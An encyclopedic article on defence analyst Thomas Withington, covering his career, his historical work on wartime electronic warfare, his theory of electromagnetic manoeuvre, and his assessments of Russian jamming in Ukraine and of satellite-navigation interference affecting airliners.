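# Thomas Withington: career, writings and views on electronic warfare and AI

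## Career, affiliations and field of work

Thomas Withington is a British defence journalist, analyst and historian who specialises in electronic warfare (EW), the military use of radio and other electromagnetic energy to attack, to protect or to gather information. He also writes on radar and military communications. He is an Associate Fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, and edits EW coverage for the trade magazine Armada International. He writes about artificial intelligence mainly in the context of cognitive EW, in which machine learning helps to interpret radio signals and to choose or recommend a response.

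### From aviation history to electronic warfare

Withington started out as a historian of aircraft. *Thomas Withington*, a short biography from the British military history publisher Osprey Publishing, describes him as an independent defence and aviation historian based in London. By then he had written for the Financial Times, The Observer and The Guardian, as well as for specialist publications. He was a consultant historian to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a research body of the UK Ministry of Defence, and military history editor for Summertime Publishing. He had also written video documentaries on air power and contributed regularly to the BBC, CNN and Channel Four news. The biography is undated and does not detail his work for Dstl. Osprey prints the same text beside a book it published in February 2006, so it probably describes his career in the mid-2000s.

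That book, Withington's *B-1B Lancer Units in Combat* (2006), is a 96-page illustrated account of an American bomber's service over Iraq, the Balkans and Afghanistan. *Thomas Withington*, a page in the online book catalogue LibraryThing, lists two more: a companion volume on the B-2 bomber, also from 2006, and *Wild Weasel Fighter Attack* (2008). It is a history of the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), which means destroying, disrupting or evading the radars, communications and weapons that defend airspace. Much of that work is electronic, and Withington continued to write about the subject.

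The University of Birmingham awarded Withington a doctorate in 2018 under his full name, Thomas Jeavons Withington. His thesis, *Bomber command's electronic warfare policy and suppression of enemy air defence posture*, concerns the Royal Air Force's electronic campaign against German air defences in the Second World War. Peter Gray supervised it in the Department of History, and the university's record lists the Royal Air Force as a funder. Withington's earlier degrees are harder to establish because the biographies printed by RUSI, Osprey and conference organisers omit them.

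He was writing for Armada by 2021 at the latest, since one of his articles there looks ahead to radar deliveries that the Dutch Army expected that year. He appears as Electronic Warfare Editor on the masthead of his *Electronic Warfare* (2025), a supplement that Armada timed for an EW conference in Tartu, Estonia, that September.

The start of his association with RUSI is equally hard to date. RUSI's profile, *Dr Thomas Withington*, places him in Military Sciences but gives no date of appointment. He was affiliated by 19 November 2023, when The New York Times cited him as an EW expert at the institute in *The Invisible War in Ukraine Being Fought Over Radio Waves* (2023), which RUSI lists among its press mentions. A month later, RUSI published his *Manoeuvre Warfare and the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2023), which names him as an Associate Fellow.

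A RUSI associate fellowship links an outside specialist to the institute and can be held alongside a job elsewhere. When RUSI appointed the former US deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger as a Distinguished Fellow in July 2025, it described its Associate, Senior and Distinguished Fellows as a network that provides the institute with knowledge and experience. Benedict Wilkinson was a RUSI associate fellow while working as a senior research fellow at King's College London, according to his author biography at The Conversation. Withington's title is therefore evidence that RUSI values his expertise, but it does not make his articles for Armada or other publishers RUSI research.

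Some biographies instead call him a RUSI "Research Associate", including NATO Defense College's *Thomas Withington* and a speaker's biography from SmallSat Europe, a conference on small satellites. RUSI's own usage is the better guide, and Defence IQ's *Thomas Withington*, a biography from the organisers of a 2026 air defence conference, follows it. He is also a Senior Non-Resident Associate Fellow at the NATO Defense College, the alliance's school for senior officers and officials. The college lists his expertise as EW, military communications, and cyber warfare at the tactical and operational levels. It also does not give the date of his appointment.

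All four of these organisations describe him in almost the same words as "an award-winning analyst and writer", but none names the award, the year or the body that gave it. The similar wording suggests a single text that he or an early host supplied, so the repetition adds little support for the claim. EMSOPEDIA's *Thomas Withington*, a contributor's biography in an online encyclopaedia of the field, mentions his consultancy and doctorate but no award. The shared text also mentions consultancy for "leading government and private sector clients" without naming any. SmallSat Europe adds that he regularly does field work in Ukraine, the Middle East and the southern Mediterranean.

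### Outlets and output

Most of Withington's writing appears in the trade press, whose readers buy, sell or operate military equipment. He writes two monthly columns for Armada International, both listed in *Dr. Thomas Withington*, the magazine's index of his articles. Radio Roundup covers military communications and Spectrum SitRep covers EW, each through short items on products, procurement programmes and operations. He also writes single-subject articles for the magazine, including pieces in early 2025 on a reorganisation of China's armed forces, on shortcomings in Russian tactical communications that the fall of the Assad regime in Syria may have exposed, and on satellite navigation jamming around Grozny when an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft was lost.

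Armada International, one of several outlets he writes for, listed 558 posts under his name in early 2025. The count is a rough measure of how much he writes but gives little indication of depth, since a post may be a long analysis or a few paragraphs on a new radio.

The supplements are longer. The 2025 one has three chapters on how far EW and cyberwarfare should merge, and its first chapter explains the basics of both. Armada's podcast, Radioflash!, is a series of short interviews; two from 2025 lasted ten and fifteen minutes. Its guests have included the historian Tony Redding, on whether British nuclear bombers could have got through Soviet air defences, and Juliana Suess, a RUSI researcher, on attacks against satellites. Withington's *Armada Analysis* lists these and other early episodes, and a later listing there includes the August 2025 interview with Karen Haigh, co-author of a textbook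 on cognitive EW.

He writes explanatory articles for Australian Defence Business Review (ADBR). ADBR's *Dr Thomas Withington* lists pieces on how modern electronically scanned radars work, the merits of radars with transmitters and receivers in different places, the use of AI in EW, and the division of EW tasks among several platforms. He also edits a monthly newsletter on command and communications systems, the Digital Battlespace edition of Shephard Media's *Decisive Edge Newsletter*.

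He argues at greater length in the RUSI article and in two papers listed on The Defence Horizon Journal's page *Thomas Withington*. One is on Russian electronic warfare in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the other is on the theory of movement in the electromagnetic spectrum. He has also written history for From Balloons to Drones, a website on air power.

He also has links with the Association of Old Crows, the professional body for EW. One of its regional directors, the Norwegian EW officer Major Erik Bamford, discussed EW in cities on Radioflash!, where he covered how radio waves bounce off hard surfaces and how there may be millions of civilian transmitters. Withington appears in Naylor Network's *Quoted*, from the daily paper of an event run by the association's journal. He said there that researchers outside government paid little attention in the 1990s to electromagnetic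 pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can disable electronics, because a large nuclear exchange seemed unlikely at the time. He said tension with Russia and China had revived the concern.

### Attack, protection and support

EW has three branches. Electronic attack disrupts an enemy's radars, radios and navigation, while electronic protection safeguards one's own. Electronic support collects signals and uses the information, for example to warn a pilot that a radar is tracking the aircraft. Electronic support overlaps with signals intelligence (SIGINT), which is gathered from intercepted communications and radar signals. Specialists divide SIGINT into communications intelligence, from radio and telephone traffic, and electronic intelligence, mainly from radars.

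Withington's article *#DesertStorm30* describes how signals intelligence was collected in the 1991 Gulf War. Before the air campaign against Iraq, American satellites probably swept the country's transmissions broadly for signals that might belong to air defences. Aircraft then flew close to the border to examine those signals in detail. The aim was to learn which radars Iraq had and where they stood, which would expose gaps in coverage, and to find regular habits. If a missile battery switched its radar off every evening, for example, planners could send aircraft through at that hour. The Iraqis knew that the coalition was listening and kept their transmissions to a minimum, a practice known as emission control. Coalition warplanes responded by probing the defences to tempt the operators into switching on their radars. Withington's source for the satellite sweep is a confidential interview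 with an American intelligence expert, and he presents it as only nearly certain because the details remain secret.

Withington has written for Armada about the controlled reception pattern antenna, which helps protect satellite navigation receivers from jamming. The antenna combines several receiving elements so that a receiver can reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer while still picking up the satellites. The US government removed the antenna from one of its main lists of arms export controls.

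Jamming and spoofing are the two traditional forms of electronic attack. Jamming drowns a receiver in interference. In the 2025 supplement, Withington compares it to trying to hear a friend at a concert, where the friend's voice is the wanted signal and the music is the jamming. Spoofing feeds the receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Operators usually know something is wrong when they are jammed, but may carry on with bad information when they are spoofed.

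His worked example of spoofing concerns radar. A radar sends out a pulse of radio energy, which travels at the speed of light, strikes a target and comes back as an echo. The time covers a journey out and a journey back, so the range is the speed of light multiplied by the time and divided by two. Withington's radar sends one pulse a second and receives an echo after 0.0025 seconds:

299,792 km per second × 0.0025 seconds ÷ 2 = about 375 km

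The supplement gives this as 374 km, which is close enough, but its figure of 126 nautical miles is wrong. A nautical mile is 1.852 km, so the correct figure is about 202. Someone may have converted the distance twice, first from 375 km to 233 ordinary miles, then dividing by 1.852 to get 126. The error does not affect the reasoning that follows.

The target in the example is a combat aircraft with equipment that samples the incoming pulse, copies its frequency and strength, and transmits imitations. Withington calls this equipment the electronic support measure, although strictly that term refers to the receiver, and a jammer does the transmitting. The radar receives the true echo at 0.0025 seconds and a false one at 0.0012 seconds. By the same calculation, the false target appears to be about 180 km away, roughly half the distance of the real one. The operator sees two contacts and has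 no obvious way to tell which is the aircraft.

The timing is more demanding than the supplement suggests. A pulse takes 0.00125 seconds to reach an aircraft 375 km away, which is already too late to produce a false echo at the radar at 0.0012 seconds. The aircraft therefore cannot create the nearer ghost by answering that pulse. It has to predict the next one and transmit about 50 millionths of a second before the radar does. This is easy if the radar sends pulses at a steady rate of one per second but much harder if the timing varies, which is one reason designers build in such variation as electronic protection. A ghost beyond the real aircraft is simpler to make, because the aircraft only has to wait briefly before replying.

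Withington then describes a refinement in which the aircraft gradually changes the timing of its false pulses, so that the ghost seems to move toward or away from the radar. Each millionth of a second of change shifts the ghost by about 150 metres. A moving contact is more convincing than a fixed one, and the operator may waste time on the ghost or fire a missile at it.

Radio networks are vulnerable to a cruder version of the same trick. An attacker who can transmit into a network may insert false orders or reports and lead its users to act on them.

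Satellite navigation systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS, are vulnerable for a different reason. The satellites broadcast time signals from atomic clocks, and a receiver calculates its position from the signals' travel times. The signals are very weak after travelling tens of thousands of kilometres, so a transmitter within range can overpower them with a false time signal. An error of one millionth of a second in a signal's travel time changes the calculated distance to the satellite by about 300 metres. Withington gives the example of United Airlines flight 84 from New York to Tel Aviv, which the tracking website Flightradar24 appeared to show diverting to Lebanon. The aircraft did not divert. He suggests, without claiming to know, that its receivers had picked up false signals and passed on the wrong position.

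## Historical research and the theory of electromagnetic manoeuvre

In his doctoral thesis, Withington examines how RAF Bomber Command used electronic warfare to reduce its losses over Germany, and whether its policies were proactive, anticipating changes in the German air defences, or reactive, responding to them. He uses air power theory to classify the resulting suppression of air defences by level and approach. He concludes that Bomber Command's policies were both proactive and reactive, that it worked at both the campaign and the localised level, and that it combined manoeuvrist, mass, and stealth or surprise approaches.

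In their usual military senses, campaign-level suppression aims to weaken an air defence system across a whole theatre, while localised suppression protects particular aircraft in one area for a limited time, such as during one raid. A manoeuvrist approach seeks an advantage of position or timing and attacks a weak point on which the system depends. Mass overwhelms the defenders with more jamming or more targets than they can handle. Stealth and surprise keep them from noticing an attack or having a response ready. One operation can fit several of these descriptions, so finding all of them in a five-year campaign is not very surprising. Knowing which predominated, and when, would be more informative.

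### Bomber Command and the night fighters

In *A Moving Experience*, an undated essay for The Defence Horizon Journal, Withington reuses one case from the thesis. The essay's notes cite the thesis for this case, along with web pages he consulted in December 2020 and January 2021.

In December 1942, Bomber Command began jamming the high-frequency radios that directed German fighters. Air Vice Marshal Edward Addison, the RAF's deputy director of signals, expected the Germans to switch to higher frequencies and urged the development of very-high-frequency jammers before they did. The Germans switched as he had predicted. The original jamming was reactive because it targeted a network already in use, while Addison's preparations were proactive. They were also manoeuvrist because they threatened the frequencies to which the Germans would escape.

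Withington describes a case in more detail, with figures, in an article for From Balloons to Drones about the Lichtenstein-BC, a radar carried by German night fighters. Ground radars first detected the bombers. The Germans had divided the approaches into boxes, each with one radar to follow a fighter and another to find a bomber. A controller guided the fighter to just under one nautical mile (1.8 km) from the bomber, and the fighter's crew then used the Lichtenstein to close in.

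Between July and December 1942, Bomber Command lost 305 aircraft to fighters, or 2.3 per cent of all sorties, which implies about 13,000 sorties. If the risk was constant, a crew flying a standard tour of thirty operations had about a 50 per cent chance (0.977³⁰) of not being shot down by fighters. This estimate excludes losses to anti-aircraft fire and accidents.

British listeners had detected transmissions at 491 MHz but could not confirm that they came from a fighter's radar, so the RAF sent a Wellington bomber with a radio receiver to act as bait. Seventeen sorties failed to attract a fighter before a Junkers Ju-88 attacked on 2 December 1942. Pilot Officer Harold Jordan kept recording its signals after being wounded in the arm and jaw. His colleague Bill Bigoray sent the readings home in code before the pilot ditched off Kent.

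With this information, British engineers built Ground Grocer, a jammer on the Suffolk coast that began operating on 26 April 1943. It transmitted noise between 486 and 501 MHz and could cut the Lichtenstein's range from four nautical miles to 1,500 feet (457 metres), even from 222 km away. A night-fighter crew that took over from its controller 1.8 km from the bomber might then have to fly more than a kilometre closer before its radar could detect the target.

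In the thesis's terms, Ground Grocer looks reactive, because the Germans had already been using the radar for over a year, and localised, because the jammer mainly protected bombers on their outward and return journeys. Filling the radar's band with noise is closest to the mass approach.

Window, the foil strips that produced false radar echoes, is harder to classify as "proactive" or "reactive". Withington explains that engineers used the Wellington's findings to make versions that worked against the Lichtenstein. The strips had to be half a wavelength long, or about 30 cm at 491 MHz. But the RAF had already been holding Window back for more than a year when it first used the strips over Hamburg on 24–25 July 1943, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* attributes the delay to fear that the Luftwaffe would copy Window.

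### What the records can establish

Withington's article draws on the flight's operations record book, a 1945 history by Bomber Command's signals staff, and the RAF's 1950 history of radio countermeasures. These documents are good evidence of what officers knew, feared and ordered, but weaker evidence of how many bombers a jammer saved. The signals staff also had an interest in presenting their own work as successful.

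The 1950 history credits Ground Grocer with six of the seven cases of radar interference that German crews reported by the end of June 1943. This is good evidence that the jammer reached its target, but seven reports are few, and a crew with a jammed radar could still find a bomber by eye. Withington gives no comparable loss rate for the months after the jammer started. Even a fall in losses could have had other causes, including moonlight, weather, the choice of target and how closely the bombers flew together. Bomber Command had an operational research section to study such problems, and the section's history appears in the RAF's *Operational Research in the Royal Air Force*.

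Window's sudden introduction offers a better test, because fewer other things changed between one raid and the next. The test becomes less useful as the defenders adapt. The glossary in *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* lists a modification to German gun-laying radar that reduced Window's effects, a tactic of lighting clouds from below to silhouette bombers, and Naxos, a receiver that night fighters used to home in on the bombers' radar. Losses could therefore rise even while British jamming was working. Withington's claim that the countermeasures saved lives is very plausible, but his figures do not show how many.

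### Iraq in 1991

In his article on the 1991 Gulf War, Withington pursues the same interests in a much faster campaign. He also returns to the aircraft that hunted air defence radars, which he had covered in *Wild Weasel Fighter Attack* (2008). Iraq's French-supplied command network, KARI, connected local interception centres to four sector centres and a national headquarters in Baghdad. It could carry messages by radio, telephone or fibre optic cable, so one link could replace another.

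At 02:38 on 17 January 1991, American helicopters attacked Iraqi radars near the Saudi border. Stealth aircraft bombed command centres, and other aircraft entered through the gap in radar coverage while specialist aircraft jammed the remaining radars. The coalition also launched drones that imitated combat aircraft. Iraqi batteries that switched on their radars to engage the drones exposed themselves to anti-radar missiles. Batteries that kept their radars off could fire only unguided shots, and coalition aircraft attacked them with ordinary bombs.

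Withington identifies Iraq's command arrangements as the main weakness. KARI had spare communication links, but when the coalition destroyed the Baghdad headquarters, no other centre appears to have taken over its work quickly. He suggests that rigid doctrine, and perhaps officers' fear of punishment under Saddam Hussein, discouraged initiative.

Withington argues that without EW the coalition could not have disabled Iraq's defences so quickly. That is reasonable, but he also notes that the coalition had 168 days to prepare and that the Americans already knew much of Iraq's equipment from earlier wars. Bombing and jamming took place together and each made the other more effective, so the campaign is better evidence for their combined effect than for the separate contribution of EW.

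### Manoeuvre in the spectrum

In *A Moving Experience*, Withington turns these historical interests into a theory. He starts from the premise that modern forces depend on radar and radio. A commander who cannot receive information or send orders cannot use troops and weapons effectively. He then borrows from manoeuvre warfare, which seeks to defeat an enemy efficiently by gaining a better position and disrupting its decisions, rather than by destroying everything it has.

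His goal for electromagnetic manoeuvre has two stages, both adapted from American definitions of control of the air:

- **Spectrum superiority** is enough dominance to conduct electromagnetic operations at a given time and place without prohibitive enemy interference.
- **Spectrum supremacy** is a degree of superiority at which the enemy is incapable of effective interference. The published essay has "capable", an evident misprint.

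Movement in this theory mostly means changing frequency. A jammer follows an enemy radio to a new frequency or, better, blocks the likely alternatives in advance, as Addison tried to do. A force can also drive its enemy towards a weakness. If it destroys the junctions of a fibre optic network, air defenders may have to use radios, which the force can intercept or jam. It can also jam the radios first and then bomb the junctions.

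Electromagnetic manoeuvre depends on signals intelligence. Analysts must learn how the enemy normally uses the spectrum and how that changes under attack, then pick out the few transmitters that matter to the commander's plan. Speed matters too, because an enemy who is always reacting to the last change has lost the initiative. Withington expects machine learning to help by finding anomalies and weaknesses faster than people can, but he warns that it needs good data, supplied by human specialists.

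Withington does not treat attrition as the opposite of manoeuvre. Jamming a wide band of frequencies can wear down an enemy, but it may also block friendly radios and civilian networks. A force must also protect its own communications, with alternative routes and no single point of failure. He accepts that control of the spectrum may pass back and forth during a war.

Withington wants everyone in defence, including politicians, to become "spectrum minded". RUSI's *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* similarly recommends that British Army commanders understand enough to plan with EW specialists, though not every soldier needs to become a specialist.

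In the announcement for his webinar *Electromagnetic Manoeuvre* (2022), Withington asks how far manoeuvre theory applies and where it calls for caution. He is more confident in the abstract of his December 2023 RUSI Journal article, where he argues that manoeuvrist principles are "directly applicable" to the spectrum, particularly to radio, and can help forces gain and keep an advantage. He cites, among other sources, American spectrum doctrine, work on manoeuvre in cyber operations, and histories of the 1991 Gulf War and Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon.

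### How far the analogy goes

The comparison works best when each side's choices limit the other's. The Williams Foundation (2020), an Australian defence think tank, summarises the theorist William Lind's distinction between simple movement and movement relative to an enemy's position. A radio that changes frequency on a fixed schedule is only moving. Addison's plan was closer to manoeuvre because it depended on where the enemy was likely to go next.

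Frequencies are unlike ground in other ways. A radio can jump from one to another without crossing those in between, so an enemy cannot cut off its retreat by occupying them. Several users can also occupy the same frequency. An army usually wants to drive its opponent off valuable ground, but an eavesdropper may want the enemy to stay on a frequency.

Military use of the spectrum depends on geography, although Withington describes the spectrum as uninterrupted by topography. Hills and the curve of the Earth block many radio signals, and Ground Grocer worked best against fighters flying towards it. Defence IQ's *Part II*, a 2010 article that Withington cites, includes time and geographic place in its account of spectrum warfare.

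His wartime cases also involve movement at two very different speeds. An operator can retune a suitable radio almost at once, but a force whose equipment cannot reach a new frequency must build or buy replacements. Nearly five months passed between the Wellington's flight and Ground Grocer's first operation, and the Germans took until April 1944 to withdraw most of their Lichtenstein-BC radars. When changes take this long, an advantage depends as much on factories and procurement as on a commander's decisions in battle.

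*Manoeuvre Warfare*, an essay in the same journal as *A Moving Experience*, raises a broader objection, though it does not mention Withington. It argues that Western militaries have extended the language of manoeuvre to non-physical domains without an adequate theory, and that a concept applied to everything loses its meaning. The objection is weaker against radio, which has physical ranges, directions and obstacles, than against "cognitive" manoeuvre. But Withington's idea of electromagnetic manoeuvre is still very broad, covering precise jamming, deception, faster decisions and new technology, with blanket jamming as a complement. To guide a commander, it would have to specify when selective jamming is likely to work better than blanket jamming, and when neither is worth the disruption to friendly communications.

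## Analysis of Russian electronic warfare from open sources and contacts

On 4 March 2022, eight days into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Withington and Sam Cranny-Evans, both RUSI associate fellows, finished *Russian Comms in Ukraine*, a RUSI commentary on the invading forces' radios. They used open sources and contacts in Ukraine, and told readers that neither of them was there.

The Russian defence ministry had spent years giving the impression that most of its forces had modern digital radios. A paratrooper captured near Kyiv carried two such sets, but Ukrainian troops had reportedly also captured a BaoFeng UV-82HP, a Chinese civilian handset without military-grade encryption. Another prisoner complained that his officers had moved back out of radio range. Russian high-frequency (HF) transmissions were also unencrypted and easy to find. Russian forces favour HF for long-distance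 command because the signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and travel beyond the horizon, so an enemy who locates an HF transmitter may have found a headquarters.

Withington and Cranny-Evans offer several explanations without settling on one. The new radios may have been arriving late, or troops may not have trusted them. Russian investigators had already looked into fraud in the programme that produced one of the main models, the Azart. The Russians might not have cared who was listening to their HF traffic, might have been planting false information in it, or might have lacked working encryption devices. Deception looks the least likely, because Withington and Cranny-Evans had heard from Ukraine that intercepted messages matched what Russian units then did.

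JAPCC's *Electronic Warfare in Ukraine*, an article from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, identifies Russia's trouble distributing encryption keys as another cause. Soldiers can't talk to each other over encrypted radios unless they hold the same key. This would explain why Russian troops used poor radios even though the army had good ones.

Forbes' *The Russian Army's Best Long-Range Radio Vehicles Bounce Signals Off The Troposphere* (2024) quotes the commentary's remark about "lax communications discipline" when considering how Ukrainian commandos found a Russian radio vehicle. The remark came from unnamed sources and concerned some units in the first week of the war, so it is weak evidence about Russian signallers two years later.

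### The first six weeks

Withington's fullest account of the invasion is *The Underwhelming Performance Of Russian Land Forces Electronic Warfare* (2022), subtitled "Watt Happened?". It covers only the land forces from 24 February to 6 April 2022, a period that ended with the Russian withdrawal from around Kyiv.

Analysts had expected a great deal of Russian electronic warfare. Withington repeats a saying that Russian doctrine is to destroy a third of the enemy, jam another third and watch the rest collapse. He believes the army deployed all four of its regional EW brigades, which have the longest-range jammers, and 28 of the smaller EW companies that support individual brigades and divisions. He gives the total number of companies as 31 in one place and 32 in another, and his figure of 90 per cent deployed fits 31. The note for these totals cites his own talk from May 2022, so readers cannot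 trace them further.

Withington attributes the disappointing results mainly to road congestion. Marsh and woodland kept Russian columns on the roads, where they got stuck and civilians could report them by mobile phone. Russian doctrine places EW units inside larger formations, which protect them. With the columns stalled, commanders did not want to risk sending valuable jammers forward, and most stayed behind the Russian and Belarusian borders, too far away to jam Ukrainian army radios or listen to them. This account comes from Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds's early RUSI report on the invasion and is among the better-documented parts of Withington's article.

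Withington himself records an exception to this. Ukrainian troops captured the command post of a Krasukha-4, one of the large jammers that belong to the EW brigades. *The Fall and Rise of Russian Electronic Warfare*, by Clark, describes the find as a branch-covered container at an abandoned post outside Kyiv, so at least one brigade-level system had reached that area.

Withington quotes an eyewitness who called Russian EW "vicious and effective" at the start of the battle for Kyiv, when some Ukrainian units had to send messages by runner. He suspects that short-range equipment was responsible, such as the Lesochek, a backpack jammer with a range of about seven kilometres. It would have worked well against the civilian handsets that Ukrainian infantry also carried, but probably not against their American SINCGARS radios. Jamming appears to have been severe in some places and very light elsewhere,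 so "underwhelming" is accurate only as an average.

In 2022 Withington also asked whether the Russians limited their jamming because it would have disrupted their own communications. Their troops were using open radios and, after their encrypted telephone system failed, probably Ukrainian mobile networks. Later evidence makes this explanation more credible. The Economist's *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023) cites a paper in which Justin Bronk and his RUSI colleagues found "serious electronic fratricide" among Russian forces. This confirms that the problem existed, but not that fear of it led commanders to limit their jamming. Another explanation for the surviving phone networks is that Russian intelligence wanted to listen to them.

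The Ukrainians had meanwhile changed their habits after suffering from Russian EW in 2014. Soldiers were to leave their own SIM cards at home, buy new ones for the deployment, and walk at least half a kilometre from their position before making a call. The army also used cable telephones and motorcycle couriers, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. Withington thinks these measures probably made Russian EW less effective, but he cannot separate their effect from that of the traffic jams.

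Withington reports that Russia lost ten EW systems, two of them captured, based on figures from Oryx, a website that catalogues equipment losses. An expert on Russian EW told him in a confidential interview that each system takes several months to build. A confidential source in Ukraine told him that the Krasukha command post went to Britain for examination.

Eleven of the article's 41 notes cite confidential sources or what Withington calls his own proprietary information. His account of Russian action against drones depends almost entirely on unnamed people in Ukraine. They told him that the Russians could break the radio links of civilian drones, locate the pilots and shell them, but had more trouble with military models. He could partly check this before publication against a RUSI report of June 2022, which also described artillery attacks on drone control stations.

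In the author's note to *Rah, Rah, Rash Putin?*, his Armada International article from the first days of the invasion, Withington says he will protect some sources' identities and give no information about Ukrainian EW. Both decisions are easy to defend in wartime, but the second leaves another gap, because readers of the article cannot tell whether a Russian unit lost contact through its own incompetence or because the Ukrainians were jamming it.

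### Jammer range and signal strength

Russia attacked Ukraine's satellite communications mainly by hacking, and Withington asks whether it could have jammed them instead. He assumes that each of the four brigades brought one Krasukha-4 and that each could jam an area of 70,685 square kilometres. He gives no source for that area, but it is what a circle with a radius of 150 km contains:

π × 150² = about 70,686 square km

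4 × 70,686 ÷ 603,600 (the area of Ukraine) = about 47 per cent

Withington's figure of 46 per cent is possible only if the four circles do not overlap, all four jammers are working and free of other tasks, and every circle lies wholly inside Ukraine. He notes that other tasks would have made this unlikely. Placing every circle wholly inside Ukraine also conflicts with his account of where the jammers were. If each jammer were on a straight stretch of border, half its circle would be over Russia or Belarus, and the maximum for the four would fall to about 23 per cent.

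The curve of the Earth reduces the coverage much further. If a jammer's antenna is ten metres up and a satellite terminal stands two metres above flat ground, the line of sight between them ends at about 19 km. Four circles of that radius cover less than 1 per cent of Ukraine. A range of 150 km makes sense against an aircraft flying above about 1,100 metres, and airborne radars are among the Krasukha's usual targets. Withington does warn that its coverage against terminals on the ground may be "relatively localised". His conclusion that Russia would have needed far more jammers is therefore better supported than his percentage suggests.

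A different number in the article is simply wrong. Withington writes that satellite navigation signals have a power of about 50 watts by the time they reach a receiver on Earth. A year later, in RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, he gives a realistic figure of about −127 dBm. The unit measures power in decibels relative to one milliwatt, and every ten decibels is a factor of ten:

−127 dBm = 10⁻¹²·⁷ milliwatts = about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts

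Fifty watts is about 250 million billion times as much, and is closer to what the satellite transmits. A 50-watt signal spread evenly in all directions would arrive from 20,200 km away at about −135 dBm, and a satellite antenna that concentrates the power on the Earth can make up the difference. The slip does not weaken his argument, since the true figure makes the signals even easier to jam.

*Jamming JDAM* is about an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. Leaked US documents had shown concern that Russian jamming was making some of these bombs miss. Withington calculates how strong the signal from an R-330Zh, a Russian army jammer with a reported output of 10 kilowatts, would be at its full range of 30 km. He gives the starting power as −70 dBm, which should be +70, but his answer of −53 to −56 dBm is right for a clear line of sight, so the sign error seems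 to be only in the text. At that strength, the jamming is 13 million to 25 million times as powerful as the satellite signal.

The range is less certain than the arithmetic. "Watt Happened?" gives the same jammer an area of 706 square kilometres, which implies a radius of 15 km. A 30 km radius would quadruple that area. Targets at different heights could explain the difference, but Withington does not discuss it.

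Such a powerful signal may not defeat the bomb. An encrypted military signal can stop the receiver from accepting a crude imitation, and a controlled reception pattern antenna can help against a single jammer. An EW expert told Withington that a powerful enough jammer might still drown out the encrypted signal, and he adds that several jammers in different places would be harder to ignore. If the bomb loses satellite guidance, its inertial system, which tracks its movements with onboard sensors, can bring it within about 30 metres of the target instead of five. That may be close enough to hit a warehouse but not a single vehicle. Jamming at such high power is also risky, because the Ukrainians can locate the transmitter and shell it.

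### How Russian performance changed

The best-known evidence of Russian success concerns Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell. In a January 2025 paper for RUSI, Jack Watling and Noah Sylvia report that 70 per cent of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, and that most of the misses came from wrong coordinates. By August 2023 the hit rate had fallen to 6 per cent, which Watling and Sylvia attribute to Russian EW. If coordinate errors stayed as common, jamming was defeating about nine in ten of the shells that would otherwise have hit.

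The Economist dates the change to March 2023, when weeks passed without a recorded hit. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute gave the same percentages in testimony to the US Congress in 2024. *Ukraine War Thread Part 2*, a forum post that reproduces a news report, shows that he was citing Watling, so his testimony is not a second measurement.

Russian jamming affected some guided weapons much less than Excalibur. Nearly 90 per cent of the American GBU-39 glide bombs that Ukraine dropped were hitting their targets in spring 2024, according to The Aviationist's *US-made GBU-39 SDB Glide Bomb is Beating Russian Jamming In Ukraine* (2024).

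None of this refutes Withington's verdict on the first six weeks. The shells began to fail almost a year after those weeks, and their failure is little evidence of how well Russia jammed radios, his main subject. He had also anticipated the change. He ends "Watt Happened?" with the RUSI report of June 2022, which warned against judging Russian EW by its early performance. In The War Zone's *Russia's Electronic Warfare Capabilities Have Had Mixed Results Against Ukraine*, from about the same time, he notes reports of heavier jamming in the east, where supply lines were shorter and the army could bring its equipment closer. He also tells NATO not to be complacent.

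Later work largely supports his account. Colom Piella and Marzal Ruano (2025), in *Has Russian Electronic Warfare Underperformed in the Ukrainian Conflict?*, conclude that Russia had corrected its course by November 2022 and that its EW then performed as the West had expected before the war, although important weaknesses remained. By 2023 Russia had about one major EW system for every 10 km of front, usually some 7 km behind it, according to a RUSI report quoted in the blog post *Emitting jamming beams discloses a jammer's location*. Previously, a few large jammers had waited across the border. The equipment did much better once it was within range, which fits his explanation of the early failure.

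Specialists still disagreed about how good Russian EW was. Edward Stringer, a retired RAF air marshal, told The Economist in July 2023 that it was "eminently beatable", but Withington came to rate it more highly. *Russian Electronic Warfare*, which he wrote with the political scientist Olga Chiriac for the Irregular Warfare Initiative in about 2024, describes Russia's use of EW in Syria and Ukraine as extensive and effective, and better integrated with fighting units than NATO's. It also states that Russian jamming had degraded even the encrypted GPS signal, which Withington had thought in mid-2022 might be out of reach. Some of the paper's evidence is weak, however, including a claim about jamming Turkish drones that comes from Rostec, the Russian state arms company.

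Jamming one's own side has remained a problem through all these changes. Watling and Sylvia describe periods when both armies turn down their jammers because their commanders want pictures from their own drones. Each side then flies its drones on frequencies close to the other's, so neither can jam the enemy without losing its own pictures. Withington's guess about 2022 involved the same dilemma with radios and telephones.

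### Satellite navigation and civil aircraft

Journalists most often ask Withington about jamming that affects airliners, and he has answered fairly consistently that Russia is mainly trying to protect itself. He told the Financial Times for *How GPS warfare is playing havoc with civilian life* (2024) that the main motive was to shield military targets from drones and guided weapons. In The Telegraph's *Putin's secret electronic weapon playing havoc with airliners' GPS* (2024), he thought the jamming in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, was "ostensibly" defensive and reflected fear of NATO's satellite-guided missiles.

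In The Telegraph's *Hundreds of RAF flights had GPS jammed by Russia*, Withington doubts that Russia is deliberately trying to cause chaos in the air, but calls the jamming "very irresponsible" because it affects both navigation and air traffic control. He accepts that countries sometimes need to jam in self-defence.

Todd Humphreys, who studies navigation security at the University of Texas, interprets the same activity differently. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), he accepts that much of it is tied to the war but thinks interference far from the front, including from Kaliningrad, is more likely to be offensive. A report by six European states for the International Civil Aviation Organization counted almost 123,000 affected flights.

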